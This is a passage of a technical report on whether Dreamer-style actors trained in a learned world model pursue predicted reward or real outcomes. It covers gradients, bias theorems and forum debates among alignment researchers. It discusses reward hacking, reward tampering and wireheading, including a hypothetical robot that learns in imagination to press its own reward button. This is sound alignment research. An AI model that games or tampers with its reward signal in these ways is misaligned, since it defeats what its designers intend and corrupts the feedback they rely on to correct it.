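# Whether an actor trained in imagination seeks the world model's predicted reward or real outcomes

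## How an actor is trained in imagination, and what the question means

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and chooses an action, and its environment returns a new observation and a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Model-free methods, such as the DQN program that learned to play Atari games, learn directly from the results of actions and need a lot of practice. Model-based methods also learn to predict what the environment will do, and use the predictions as extra practice. *Introducing Dreamer* (Hafner, 2020) compared the two on 20 simulated control tasks. The model-based agents needed under 5 million frames, or 28 hours of simulated time, while the model-free agents needed 100 million frames, or 23 days.

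The predicting network, called a world model, learns from recorded experience what follows from an action. The survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* uses the term more broadly, for any learnable internal representation that lets an agent simulate its environment. Some agents do nearly all their training inside a world model. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) defines the practice in its title as training a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, on sequences that a learned dynamics model generates and a learned reward model scores, with no contact with the environment during the update. "Imagination" is a technical term here and implies nothing about inner experience. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes this kind of training as "background planning" because the planning happens during training and not at the moment of action.

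The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer family, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google and the University of Toronto began in 2019. *DiffDreamer* (2026), a paper on flying small quadrotors, still uses the third generation, DreamerV3, as its representative example.

An actor trained in imagination learns to increase the reward that its own world model predicts, and that prediction can be wrong. This raises the question of whether the trained actor pursues predicted reward or actual outcomes in the environment. Both halves of that question are ambiguous, and clarifying them requires some knowledge of how the actor is trained.

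### The training loop

The training loop begins with real experience. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) start their agent with five episodes of random actions, then alternate 100 training steps with one new episode. They add noise to the agent's actions so that it tries things it otherwise would not. After every action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, which this report calls the environment reward, and the program stores both along with the action.

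Next, the world model learns from the stored sequences. An encoder network compresses each observation, and a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines the result with what came before. Together they produce the latent state, a compact summary of the situation. Several smaller networks take this state as input. A decoder reconstructs the original observation, which makes the latent state retain information about the scene. Another network predicts whether the episode will continue. The dynamics predictor estimates the next latent state without access to the next observation, so the model can run independently of the environment.

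The reward head is the part of the world model that predicts reward from the latent state. Its output is the predicted reward. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, the paper that introduced DreamerV2, model the reward as a bell curve of fixed width around the head's output, so that the training loss comes down to squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} = -\ln p_\phi(r_t \mid s_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\hat r_t - r_t)^2 + \text{constant}$$

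Here $s_t$ is the latent state at time $t$, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward, $r_t$ is the recorded environment reward, and $\phi$ denotes the world model's parameters. DreamerV3 keeps the same label but changes the form of this regression. Its reward head assigns probabilities to a set of unevenly spaced values, and training moves probability towards the two values nearest the recorded reward. This handles rewards of very different sizes better.

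The reward head affects training even before it has learned anything. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) found that a reward head and critic with random starting weights can output large rewards that nothing in the environment justifies, which delays learning. Setting the output weights to zero at the start largely fixed the problem.

The program starts from latent states that the encoder inferred from real observations. For each one, the actor, the network that chooses actions, picks an action and the dynamics predictor supplies the next latent state. These two steps repeat about fifteen times, and the resulting sequence is called an imagined rollout. DreamerV2 runs 2,500 rollouts in parallel on a single graphics processor. Because each rollout starts from a situation the agent really met, it extends only about fifteen predicted steps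 beyond recorded experience.

Fifteen steps is short for a task that may last thousands, so two networks share the scoring. The reward head scores each state along the rollout. The critic, a network that predicts the total future reward from a latent state, estimates what would come after the rollout ends. The λ-return (lambda-return) blends them, working backwards from the last step:

$$R^\lambda_t = \hat r_t + \gamma\, c_t \big[(1-\lambda)\, v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big], \qquad R^\lambda_T = v(s_T)$$

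$R^\lambda_t$ is the estimated return from step $t$ onwards, and $T$ is the last step of the rollout. The discount $\gamma$, 0.997 in DreamerV3, makes later rewards count slightly less. The flag $c_t$ is 1 if the model predicts that the episode continues and 0 if it predicts that the episode ends. $v(s)$ is the critic's estimate for a latent state. λ, 0.95 in Dreamer, controls how soon the calculation uses the critic. At 0 it uses one predicted reward and then the critic, and at 1 it adds up every predicted reward in the rollout first.

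For example, in a rollout of three states, the reward head might predict 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, while the critic values the second at 0.5 and the third at 0.4. The formula then gives a return of about 1.40 from the second state and about 1.35 from the first. If the real environment would have given no reward at the second state, the estimate would still be 1.35, and the actor's update would favour the actions that led there just as strongly as if the reward were real. With an accurate reward head and the same critic, the return from the first state would have been about 0.40.

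The critic appears late in the rollout but can account for most of the return. At a discount of 0.997, an agent that earned the same reward at every step forever would collect less than 5 percent of its discounted return within sixteen steps, and the critic has to supply the rest. It learns mainly by regression towards the same λ-returns, which are built from predicted rewards and its own estimates for later states.

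The actor's update then raises the λ-return, plus a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. The 2019 Dreamer agent backpropagates through the world model to work out how a slight change in an action would change the predicted reward. The published DreamerV3 instead uses the REINFORCE estimator, which makes a sampled action more probable the further its return exceeded the critic's estimate. Neither version's actor update changes the world model, including its reward head, so the actor can raise its score only by choosing imagined actions for which the head predicts high reward.

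Finally, the updated actor returns to the environment and adds new experience to the recordings. This is called online training because the actor keeps collecting real experience as it improves. Offline training uses only a fixed set of recordings. For example, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a fixed set of recorded Minecraft play.

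### Where environment reward enters

It is nearly right to say that Dreamer's actor never receives environment reward. The recorded reward affects the actor indirectly, because the reward head is trained to predict it and the actor learns from those predictions. In later versions of DreamerV3, the recorded reward also affects the actor through the critic. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) trains the critic on imagined rollouts with a weight of 1 and on replayed real sequences with a weight of 0.3. For the replayed sequences, it uses the returns imagined at the rollouts' starting states as value estimates, then computes λ-returns over the recorded rewards. The paper adds the replay training for environments where reward is hard to predict.

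Recorded rewards therefore reach the critic without passing through the reward head, and the critic's values are used in the actor's update. The phrase "never receives environment reward" is strictly true only of that update, which has no recorded reward as a term. An argument that treats the Dreamer actor as isolated from environment reward fits the 2019 and 2020 agents better than the current one.

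The agent does not use the reward head when it acts in the real environment. The encoder and recurrent network turn the latest observation into a latent state, the actor uses that state to give a probability for each action, and the program samples one. Hafner and colleagues describe this as selecting actions "without lookahead". PlaNet, an earlier agent from the same line of work, has the same kind of world model but no actor, so for each decision it searches through many predicted action sequences and takes the best. Flipping the sign of the reward head would therefore change a trained PlaNet agent's behaviour at the next decision, but would not change a trained Dreamer agent's behaviour until training resumed.

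In the revised DreamerV3, the reward head is a single-layer network that reads the same latent state as the actor, so the actor's input contains the information the head needs in an easily extracted form. The trained actor has three layers and could in principle compute something close to the predicted reward. The architecture doesn't require it to do so, so we can't tell from the architecture alone whether it does.

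### Three senses of "seeks predicted reward"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and people who disagree about Dreamer are often talking about different ones.

In the *training sense*, an actor seeks predicted reward if its updates raise predicted reward. Every actor trained in imagination does this by construction, although its updates also reflect a small bonus for variety and whatever the critic has learned from replayed rewards. This sense describes how training pushes the network. How the finished network behaves in situations that training did not cover is a separate question.

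In the *behavioural sense*, an actor seeks predicted reward if its trained policy prefers states with high predicted reward even when the real reward differs. Ordinary successful behaviour can't show this, because predicted and real reward nearly agree and the same behaviour earns both. Evidence has to come from cases where they differ, such as when the model is wrong or the environment changes after training. If training continues, the reward head learns from the lower real reward and the disagreement disappears, so an experimenter has to observe the behaviour before then or freeze the model. An actor can seek predicted reward in the training sense but not the behavioural one, since it may never have visited the misjudged states in imagination and may have no tendency to go there.

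In the *goal sense*, the network contains something that represents predicted reward and picks actions for their expected effect on it. An actor could seek predicted reward in the behavioural sense without this. For example, if the reward head wrongly scores some grey gravel as iron ore, imagined practice could give the actor a habit of digging at grey blocks. The actor would then go to the gravel, where predicted reward is high and real reward is zero, even if nothing inside it represented reward. Such a habit is hard to distinguish from the goal. Flipping the sign of the reward head's output wouldn't separate them, because an actor with its own internal copy of the prediction would carry on as before, and so would an actor with only the habit. An experimenter would have to look inside the network, or offer the actor an unfamiliar route to a state with high predicted reward and see whether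 it takes it.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, coined the behavioural term "reward optimizer" in *Reward is not the optimization target* for an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is an agent that would rather receive the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza unrewarded. Turner says an agent can meet this definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for it. A note from September 2023 restricts the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, a class that includes PPO and REINFORCE but not Dreamer. Applying the term to an actor trained in imagination requires deciding whether "reward" means the environment's reward or the model's prediction of it.

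### Two senses of "real outcomes"

"Real outcomes" is also ambiguous. It might mean the environment reward, which is the number the environment sends, or the intended outcome, which is what the designers want to happen. The environment reward may fail to measure the intended outcome.

The Minecraft task in the DreamerV3 work shows that reward and the designers' goal can differ widely even when nobody has made a mistake. The goal was to collect a diamond. Because diamonds are rare and deep underground, the environment gives +1 for each of twelve milestones, including a plank, a stick and a furnace, with the diamond as the last. It also subtracts 0.01 for each heart of health lost and adds 0.01 for each one restored, though Hafner and colleagues say they never checked whether this helps. After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 averaged a return of 9.1, roughly three quarters of the available reward,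 but it obtained a diamond in only 0.4 percent of episodes. All its training runs found at least one diamond, which no rival method managed, so this was a real success. Still, a reader who saw only the return would greatly overestimate how often the agent collected a diamond.

An agent can also succeed without earning the reward. The environment they built on ended an episode as soon as the player broke diamond ore. They removed this rule because many successful runs stopped before the diamond reached the inventory and so earned no reward for it.

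There are then two gaps, one between predicted reward and environment reward and one between environment reward and intended outcome, and the usual names for bad behaviour in reinforcement learning attach to different places along this chain:

- Model exploitation is behaviour that scores well in the learned model and badly in the real environment because the model is wrong. The gravel digger above is a case. The fault may lie in the dynamics or in the reward head, and *On Training in Imagination* gives each its own error term.
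- Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the reward used for training and badly on the intended one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writing about language models, puts it down to the strength of the optimizer, which pushes a model towards whatever satisfies the checking function.
- Reward tampering is changing the process that produces environment reward, or the information that process receives, instead of achieving the intended outcome. In Minecraft it would mean altering the milestone counter.
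- Wireheading is securing the reward signal itself in place of what it was meant to measure. The delusion box, which the theorists Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined, is a device for something similar: it lets an agent replace its own observations with any it chooses.

When an agent trains in imagination, fresh recordings work against model exploitation, because a predicted reward that fails to arrive produces a label that corrects the reward head. But they reinforce reward hacking and reward tampering. The inflated reward goes into the dataset as the truth, a good reward head learns to predict it, and the actor then practises getting it in imagination.

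## The view that the actor pursues whatever the model predicts is rewarding

In their 2019 paper, Hafner and colleagues wrote down two objectives and kept them apart with two letters. They used *p* for whatever the real environment generates and *q* for the learned approximations that make imagination possible. The agent's task is to earn as much reward as it can under *p*, while the actor's training maximizes reward under *q*:

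$$\text{task: }\ \mathbb{E}_p\Big[\sum_{t} r_t\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{actor's objective: }\ \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_{\tau \ge t} \gamma^{\tau - t}\, \hat r_\tau\Big]$$

"Dream to Control" describes the actor as learning "actions that solve the imagination environment". Taken literally, this suggests that the trained network will pursue whatever the world model predicts is rewarding. It would appear to pursue real reward only as long as the model's predictions matched real reward.

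### One choice, two updates

The smallest possible actor makes the argument easy to check. It chooses once, between options A and B, and it consists of a single parameter θ. It picks B with probability *p*, now an ordinary probability, which is the sigmoid of θ, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The reward head is right about A and wrong about B:

| Option | Predicted reward | Environment reward |
|---|---|---|
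| A | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 1.5 | 0 |

The expected reward is $(1-p)\,r_A + p\,r_B$, and its slope with respect to θ is $p(1-p)(r_B - r_A)$. At $p = 0.5$, the predicted rewards give a slope of 0.25 × 0.5 = +0.125, so the update moves the actor towards B. The environment rewards would have given a slope of 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25, which is twice as steep and would have moved the actor towards A.

REINFORCE gets the same +0.125 by sampling. Suppose the critic has learned the average predicted reward, 1.25. Sampling B gives a return 0.25 above the critic's estimate, so the update makes B more probable, while sampling A gives a return 0.25 below it, so the update makes A less probable. Either sample moves θ by +0.125, so the actor shifts towards B even in rollouts where it picked A and the reward head's prediction for A was exactly right.

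If the model stays fixed and the updates continue, *p* approaches 1. Expected predicted reward rises from 1.25 to 1.5 while expected environment reward falls from 0.5 to 0, so a researcher who plotted only the imagined return would see steady improvement.

The bonus for varied choices does little to prevent this. Hafner and colleagues give it a weight of 0.0003 in DreamerV3, so in this example it would stop the drift only when θ reached 0.5 / 0.0003, or about 1,670, by which point the actor would practically never pick A. Even if the two predicted rewards differed by only 0.001, θ would settle at about 3.3 and the actor would choose the option with the higher prediction 97 percent of the time. Over enough updates, a very small prediction error can therefore determine which option the actor favors.

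The 2019 agent, which backpropagates through the world model, depends on the reward head even more directly. For one predicted reward one step ahead, the chain is

$$\frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \hat r}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}\cdot\frac{\partial a}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor is the slope of the reward head, the second comes from the learned dynamics and the third from the actor. None comes directly from the real environment. This actor's updates depend on how predicted reward changes between neighbouring latent states, so a reward head that is accurate on average can still push the actor in the wrong direction if its slope is wrong where the rollouts go.

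### Random error averages out and systematic error does not

Every learned predictor makes some errors, and whether they average out over thousands of rollouts depends on the kind of error. In *On Training in Imagination*, Nadav Timor and colleagues prove one result about random error and another about systematic error.

Their Theorem 2 deals with random error. Suppose the reward used for training equals the true reward plus noise. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², and each step draws it afresh, independently of what has happened so far. Average the REINFORCE update over *K* rollouts of *H* steps and call the result $\hat g$. If *g* is the gradient of the true return, then

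$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = g, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \le \mathrm{Var}[\hat g]_{\text{no noise}} + \frac{\sigma^2 H W^2}{K(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *W*² is the expected value, over rollouts, of the largest squared sensitivity of an action's log-probability to the actor's parameters. To prove the equality, they fix one rollout and average over the noise alone. Each noise term then multiplies a factor that the rollout has already settled, so it averages to zero. Noise makes individual updates less reliable, but their average still points the right way, and the bound on the extra variance shrinks in proportion to the number of rollouts.

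In the two-option example, suppose the model predicted a reward of either +1.5 or −1.5 for B, at random with equal probability. The average prediction would be 0, which is B's true reward, and the expected update would be the correct −0.25.

Proposition 2 replaces the noise with a bias, a fixed function $b(s,a)$ that adds the same error whenever the same state and action occur. Let $B(\theta)$ be the total discounted bias that the actor expects to collect. The average update $\tilde g$ then satisfies

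$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = g + \nabla_\theta B(\theta), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde g - g\|^2\big] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\tilde g^{(1)}]}{K} + \|\nabla_\theta B(\theta)\|^2$$

where $\tilde g^{(1)}$ is the update from a single rollout. The last term does not contain *K*. In the example the bias is 1.5 for B and 0 for A, so $B(\theta) = 1.5p$ and its gradient at $p = 0.5$ is 0.375. Adding that to the correct −0.25 gives the +0.125 found above. Without a critic to compare against, a single rollout contributes a variance of about 0.39. With 2,500 rollouts, the number DreamerV2 runs in parallel, the variance term falls to about 0.00016 and the bias term stays at 0.14. Extra imagination produces a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

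The reward head's errors mostly belong with Proposition 2. The head is fixed during the actor's update and returns the same prediction for the same latent state, so an error at that state recurs in every rollout that reaches it. Noise in the recorded rewards matters less, because the regression averages over it when there are enough recordings of similar situations.

A bias does no harm if the actor's choices cannot affect how much of it the actor collects. If the head overrated both options by 10, the difference between them would stay the same, and so would the expected update. But if episodes can end early, even a uniform error matters, because a constant bonus at every step makes longer episodes look better.

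Timor and colleagues prove both results for rollouts under the true dynamics. The policy acts in the real environment, and only the reward numbers are wrong. Dreamer's rollouts come from learned dynamics, and their returns end in a critic's estimate, so neither result applies to it as it stands. Part of the reasoning does carry over. The proof of Proposition 2 relies on a standard identity: the average REINFORCE update equals the gradient of expected return in whatever process generated the rollouts. That identity holds equally for the imagined process, as long as the model stays fixed during the update and the returns are complete. What does not carry over is the tidy division into the true gradient plus one term for reward bias, because errors in the dynamics add a part of their own, which may strengthen the reward bias or offset it. (The same paper's Lemma 1 allows for learned dynamics,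 but it bounds the gap in return, not the direction of the update.)

The critic is another source of the same kind of error, since it also gives a fixed estimate for each latent state. It learns from imagined returns, so it passes the reward head's mistakes back to earlier states, and the actor comes to favour actions that lead towards an overrated state. In the revised DreamerV3, the critic also learns from recorded rewards, which works against the head's mistake wherever the recordings include the overrated state.

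Whether a better world model would cure the problem depends on which part of it improves. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with a learned transition model and scores its plans with a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would probably make the policy less likely to act incompetently in unfamiliar situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement could leave the policy "planning more competently towards the wrong goal".

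Dreamer's actor does no planning when it acts, but the same point applies to its training. An actor that has learned in imagination to reach a state whose predicted reward is too high will reach it in reality if the model's dynamics are good, but may fail to if they are poor.

### What the actor has to work with

Another argument is that all the actor's information about its situation is organized around predicted reward, because the actor receives only the latent state, and that state is trained partly to make reward predictable. If the encoder gives gravel and iron ore the same latent state because the reward head treats them alike, the actor cannot learn to distinguish them using those states.

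How much this matters depends on how strongly reward shapes the latent state, and in most Dreamer agents other training objectives shape it too. Hafner and colleagues considered training the 2019 Dreamer agent's latent state on reward prediction alone. They expected this to be enough with a large and varied dataset, but thought that learning about the observations as well would help when data was limited and rewards were rare. DreamerV3 gives equal weight to the losses for observations, reward and episode continuation, although an image has thousands of values to reconstruct and the reward is a single number.

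*HarmonyDream* (2023) reports that when observation modelling dominates, the world model learns spurious correlations between actions, observations and rewards, and that giving reward modelling more emphasis removes them. This weakens the argument from inputs, because the latent state of an ordinary Dreamer agent may contain much that is unrelated to reward. But it strengthens the argument from bias, because a reward head that relies on spurious correlations will make systematic mistakes that more rollouts cannot remove. The survey *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly contrasts a latent state trained only to reconstruct observations, which may keep irrelevant detail, with one trained to predict reward, which better preserves the structure that planning needs.

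Designers can also keep the task reward from shaping the world model. The agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) use one actor and critic for exploration, which learn from an internally generated reward, and another pair for the task. A separate predictor learns the task reward, but its gradients do not reach the world model. The task actor still trains on predicted reward, but the task reward does not affect the latent state this actor reads until a later adaptation stage, when it updates the world model too. The argument from inputs therefore hardly applies to this actor, while the gradient argument applies in full, so only the gradient argument can support a general claim about training in imagination.

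Inputs matter in a different way in an example from the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*. One contributor compares two networks trained with REINFORCE to choose between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A network with no inputs learns only a habit of pulling left, and it keeps doing so if the rewards swap after training ends. A recurrent network that receives its past rewards as input learns a procedure for finding the reward. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times and then changes to the right one, even though its weights are frozen.

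A Dreamer actor falls between these cases. Its latent state includes a memory of the episode, but the networks that build the state take in observations and past actions, not rewards. The actor could therefore react to a change in payoffs within an episode only if the change appeared in its observations, for instance as a score on the screen. If it could adjust to real reward this way, that would also count against this view, since the actor would be following evidence from the environment and not the reward head's old prediction.

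### Two arguments about more capable agents

Some writers on the forum LessWrong expect stronger reinforcement learning methods to produce something closer to a reward maximizer. One of them, who posts as Max H, guessed that a Dreamer policy trained to find cheese in a maze would look more like a maximizer of the reward function than the policies trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021), some of which competently pursued the wrong goal once the test conditions changed. He reasoned that Dreamer's creators had put great effort into an algorithm that builds maximizers, whereas Langosco and colleagues needed only one good enough to produce policies they could study.

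Max H's claim is comparative, and he is otherwise cautious. He accepts that a policy trained with current methods need not act to maximize its reward function, and he doubts that any existing system clearly has values.

Alex Turner, who had worked on a maze-solving network, said he did not know DreamerV3 in detail but expected it to learn faster and still miss the cheese in some test mazes. A success rate above 90 percent would somewhat surprise him, and one above 99 percent would surprise him a great deal. Max H was willing to bet at even odds on a rate above 90 percent, and put the chance of one above 99 percent at about one in five. In another comment, Turner wrote that he planned to read more about Dreamer and might take up a bet.

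The bet would test how well Dreamer generalizes, but it would not settle whether a Dreamer actor pursues *predicted* reward. A policy that had learned to approach cheese would do as well in the test mazes as one that pursued an accurate prediction of reward. And if the cheese had always been in one part of the maze during training, the reward head might have learned to predict reward for that place instead of for the cheese. An actor that pursued that prediction perfectly would then miss the cheese, and Max H would lose his bet.

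His reason has a similar limit. Dreamer's developers compared versions of their algorithm by the scores they earned in real environments. Choosing versions by those scores favours agents whose predictions match the environment, so his reason supports at most the claim that Dreamer actors pursue environment reward.

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, makes the broader claim in the same discussion that reward is the optimization target for smart reinforcement learning agents. He starts from the note in which Turner restricted *Reward is not the optimization target* to model-free methods. Herd says humans are model-based, at least for important decisions, because they predict the outcomes of their options and choose among them. He expects the same of any capable agent. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated sum of future rewards, and estimates those rewards fairly accurately,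 is optimizing for reward. He expects agents to optimize for reward more strictly as they get better at estimating and deciding.

Herd himself raises the obvious objection that people don't always seem to pursue reward. People sacrifice their lives for others, and most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that simulates a life of perfect experiences. Herd answers that people do optimize for reward, but badly. They imagine a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems, and the thought of abandoning their families is vivid enough to outweigh everything the machine offers. This makes his claim hard to test, because any refusal to pursue reward can be explained as a poor estimate of it. Herd acknowledges that his answer rests on theory rather than experiments, and that some systems will not optimize for reward.

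Dreamer does not clearly meet Herd's condition, which concerns how an agent picks its actions. PlaNet meets it directly because it searches before each decision, while Dreamer compares predicted returns only during training. Turner and Max H both treated this difference as relevant. Turner said that planning with the world model at decision time would make DreamerV3 "a more substantially different story", and Max H replied that the agent does no such search.

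Herd's argument would apply to Dreamer's actor if the actor had learned to estimate future reward internally. The contributor who described the two levers points out that we can't tell whether a network does this from the label "model-based". A model-free algorithm can produce a network that models its environment and plans inside its own activations. Conversely, planning takes a lot of computation, so engineers often distil a planner's results into a faster policy that does no planning. Dreamer's actor is close to this second case, a fast policy used in place of a search.

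The gradient argument is therefore the main support for this view. It proves that the actor seeks predicted reward in the sense that training pushes it toward that reward, even where environment reward would push it the other way.

The two-option example does not prove the behavioural sense of this view. The actor comes to prefer B because it samples B repeatedly under a model that never changes. An agent that keeps collecting experience in a large environment may meet neither condition.

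The gradient argument is even further from establishing the goal sense. Every step of it applies to the two-option actor, which is a single number and so cannot contain a representation of reward.

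## The view that predicted reward shapes behaviour without becoming a goal

The two-option actor learns to pick B although nothing inside it represents reward. Alex Turner thinks that trained networks in general are more like this than people suppose. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward changes a network during training without making the network want reward. He disputes the assumption that a capable enough agent will become a reward optimizer and choose reward over the task.

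### What reward does to a network

Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because the everyday word implies something the recipient enjoys. In his example, a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. Just before each press, the robot's network is computing things about trash, such as how to grip it, and the update strengthens those computations. On Turner's account, even if the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it has no particular reason to press it. No computation aimed at the button was active when an update arrived, so none was strengthened.

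In November 2022 Turner corrected part of this. Policy-gradient updates make certain actions more likely in certain situations, but they do not always strengthen whatever computation came before the reward. The button argument needs only the weaker claim about actions, because the robot never received an update after pressing the button in training.

Turner also answers two standard reasons for expecting reward optimizers. The first is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. He replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Evolution likewise selected for genetic fitness without producing people who aim to maximize it.

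The other reason comes from theorems that guarantee convergence to the best policy for a reward function. In value iteration, for example, value repeatedly spreads from each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the far side of the world were extremely rewarding, its value would eventually spread to whatever state the agent was in, and the agent would set off to get it. But the theorems assume that the agent tries everything, and a real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action once.

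Turner presents his conclusion as likely, not certain. He expects generally intelligent agents to have some weaker, secondary values related to reward, and he accepts that some algorithm might train true reward optimizers.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to bring reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time, unless reward and task completion match perfectly, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, answered that reward and task completion may match well enough early in training for the agent to settle on the task first. Byrnes would still have softened Turner's claim from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily try".

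Christiano's argument readily applies to Dreamer, because the actor's input already contains what it needs to compute predicted reward for the current state. But to choose actions by predicted reward, the actor would also have to work out which state each action leads to, and it isn't given that information when it acts. A habit of picking the same actions is easier for a three-layer network to learn.

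### Whether the argument covers training in imagination

Turner's argument may apply to an actor trained in imagination, even though his September 2023 note uses the label "model-free". He has since written that the note describes the case he analysed, and that he thinks the lesson applies more widely. In the essay itself, he wrote that he had considered a few model-based setups and expected the key lessons to hold, although the setup would affect which values an agent develops.

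The update rule gives him a good start. With the REINFORCE estimator, each sampled action changes the actor's parameters θ by an amount proportional to

$$\big(R_t - v(s_t)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the return that followed, $v(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. In a model-free agent, $R_t$ comes from rewards the environment sent after a real action. In DreamerV3 it is the λ-return after an imagined one. Hafner and colleagues also divide the difference by the typical range of returns when that range is large and add the small bonus for variety, but the form is the same. In both cases the return only sets the size and sign of the change. The actor does not take it as an input.

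Turner argues that no update has favoured pressing the button because his robot has never pressed it. This need not hold for a robot trained in imagination, which could practise the press thousands of times without touching the real button.

Suppose the robot's camera films the trainer pressing the button just before every reward. In the recordings, "the trash is in the can" and "the button is down" then predict reward equally well, and the reward head may come to rely on the button. If the dynamics predictor has also learned roughly what happens when an arm pushes an object, an imagined rollout in which the arm drifts onto the button would end in a state that the head scores highly, and REINFORCE would make the drift more likely. A movement that the actor makes once in 2,000 tries would turn up about once in each batch of 2,500 imagined rollouts, while a real robot would need about 2,000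 physical attempts to make it.

This chain can fail at any step. If the reward head has learned to predict reward from the trash, or if the model does not predict that the button will go down, the imagined press gets no reward and Turner's conclusion holds. But whether tampering gets reinforced depends on how the world model extrapolates as well as on what the robot has done.

A commenter defending Turner's view on *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities researchers* accepted that training will reinforce any cheat the AI finds, but added that this matters little where cheating in training is impossible. Imagination makes more cheats possible, because the agent can practise in the model a cheat that it could not yet carry out in reality. Digging up worthless gravel would correct the agent's mistake, but the first real press of the reward button would not, because the button does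 produce reward and the new recording would confirm the reward head's prediction.

Turner advises anyone worried about an accidental press early in training to keep the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it. This would still help with Dreamer. Its rollouts start from recorded situations and last about fifteen steps, so few would reach a button the robot had never been near.

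He also expects a capable agent that cares about trash to decline to press the button, because it would foresee that pressing it would change what it cares about. Dreamer lacks this protection because its world model predicts the environment, and nothing in the agent predicts how an update will change the actor.

Imagination also weakens Turner's reply to the convergence theorems. An action that would destroy a real robot does no damage in a rollout, so the actor can explore much more boldly. The critic also passes predicted reward back to earlier latent states, much as value iteration does. Coverage is still far from complete, though, because the critic learns only about states that appear in rollouts or recordings.

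The 2019 agent fits Turner's account worst because its training follows the gradient of predicted reward through the model. An update can therefore push the actor towards a nearby state with a higher predicted reward, even if no rollout has visited that state.

An actor that learned to press the button in this way might have no representation of reward. It would still count as a reward optimizer by Turner's definition if it reliably chose the button over the trash, because the definition depends only on what the actor chooses. So reward could shape this actor's behaviour without becoming its goal, as this view holds, and Turner's forecast about its behaviour could still be wrong.

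### Search on a reward criterion

In later exchanges Turner gave a different test that does not depend on the label "model-free". A system optimizes for reward, he says, if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every course of action and picks the one with the highest expected reward. In his view AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, does not qualify, although it searches before every move, because its search relies on a network's estimate of how good each position is. The network learned its estimates from reward, but it may have learned to rate positions by something that only correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces.

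He was arguing with gwern, who described the two levers. Gwern thinks AlphaZero plainly optimizes reward. A long enough search reaches finished games, which the rules score as won or lost, and those scores override the network's mistakes. The network only saves time, like a cache. Gwern points to Go programs that give up territory when they are ahead to make victory safer. Their search counts wins and ignores the margin, so they drop usual proxies such as territory when those stop helping.

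Turner's test groups Dreamer's actor with AlphaZero and places it even further from AIXI, because the actor doesn't search when it acts. Its training is closer to search, but on long tasks most of the return comes from the critic, which is a learned estimate like AlphaZero's. PlaNet passes the test much more clearly because it searches before each decision.

Gwern's reply about AlphaZero doesn't transfer well to Dreamer, because it depends on the exact rules of Go. Those rules score a finished game correctly, and Dreamer has no equivalent. More imagined practice can correct the critic's errors about what the world model predicts, but not the world model's own errors. If the reply did transfer, it would show that Dreamer's training optimizes predicted reward, which already follows from the gradient argument.

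Gwern's comparison with a cache may even support Turner's view. In another discussion, gwern mentions chess endgame databases, which store perfect play but contain nothing recognizable as a model of chess. They do not include whatever model their makers used to compute the moves. Dreamer's actor could similarly store the results of optimizing predicted reward without representing that reward.

Turner's *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* restates his claim that policy-gradient training will not produce systems that primarily try to optimize the reward function for its own sake. His example of such a system is one that searches, while running, for an input that maximally activates its own reward model. A Dreamer agent has a reward model, the reward head, but the actor has no access to its output at run time. To behave like Turner's example, the actor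 would need to contain both a copy of the head and a search procedure within its own layers.

### How a model-free rule can produce a reward-seeker

Turner's scope note does not satisfy gwern, who thinks the claim fails even for model-free policy gradients because a network can end up running a different kind of procedure from the rule that trains it. He supports this with the two-lever example, which he credits to the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick.

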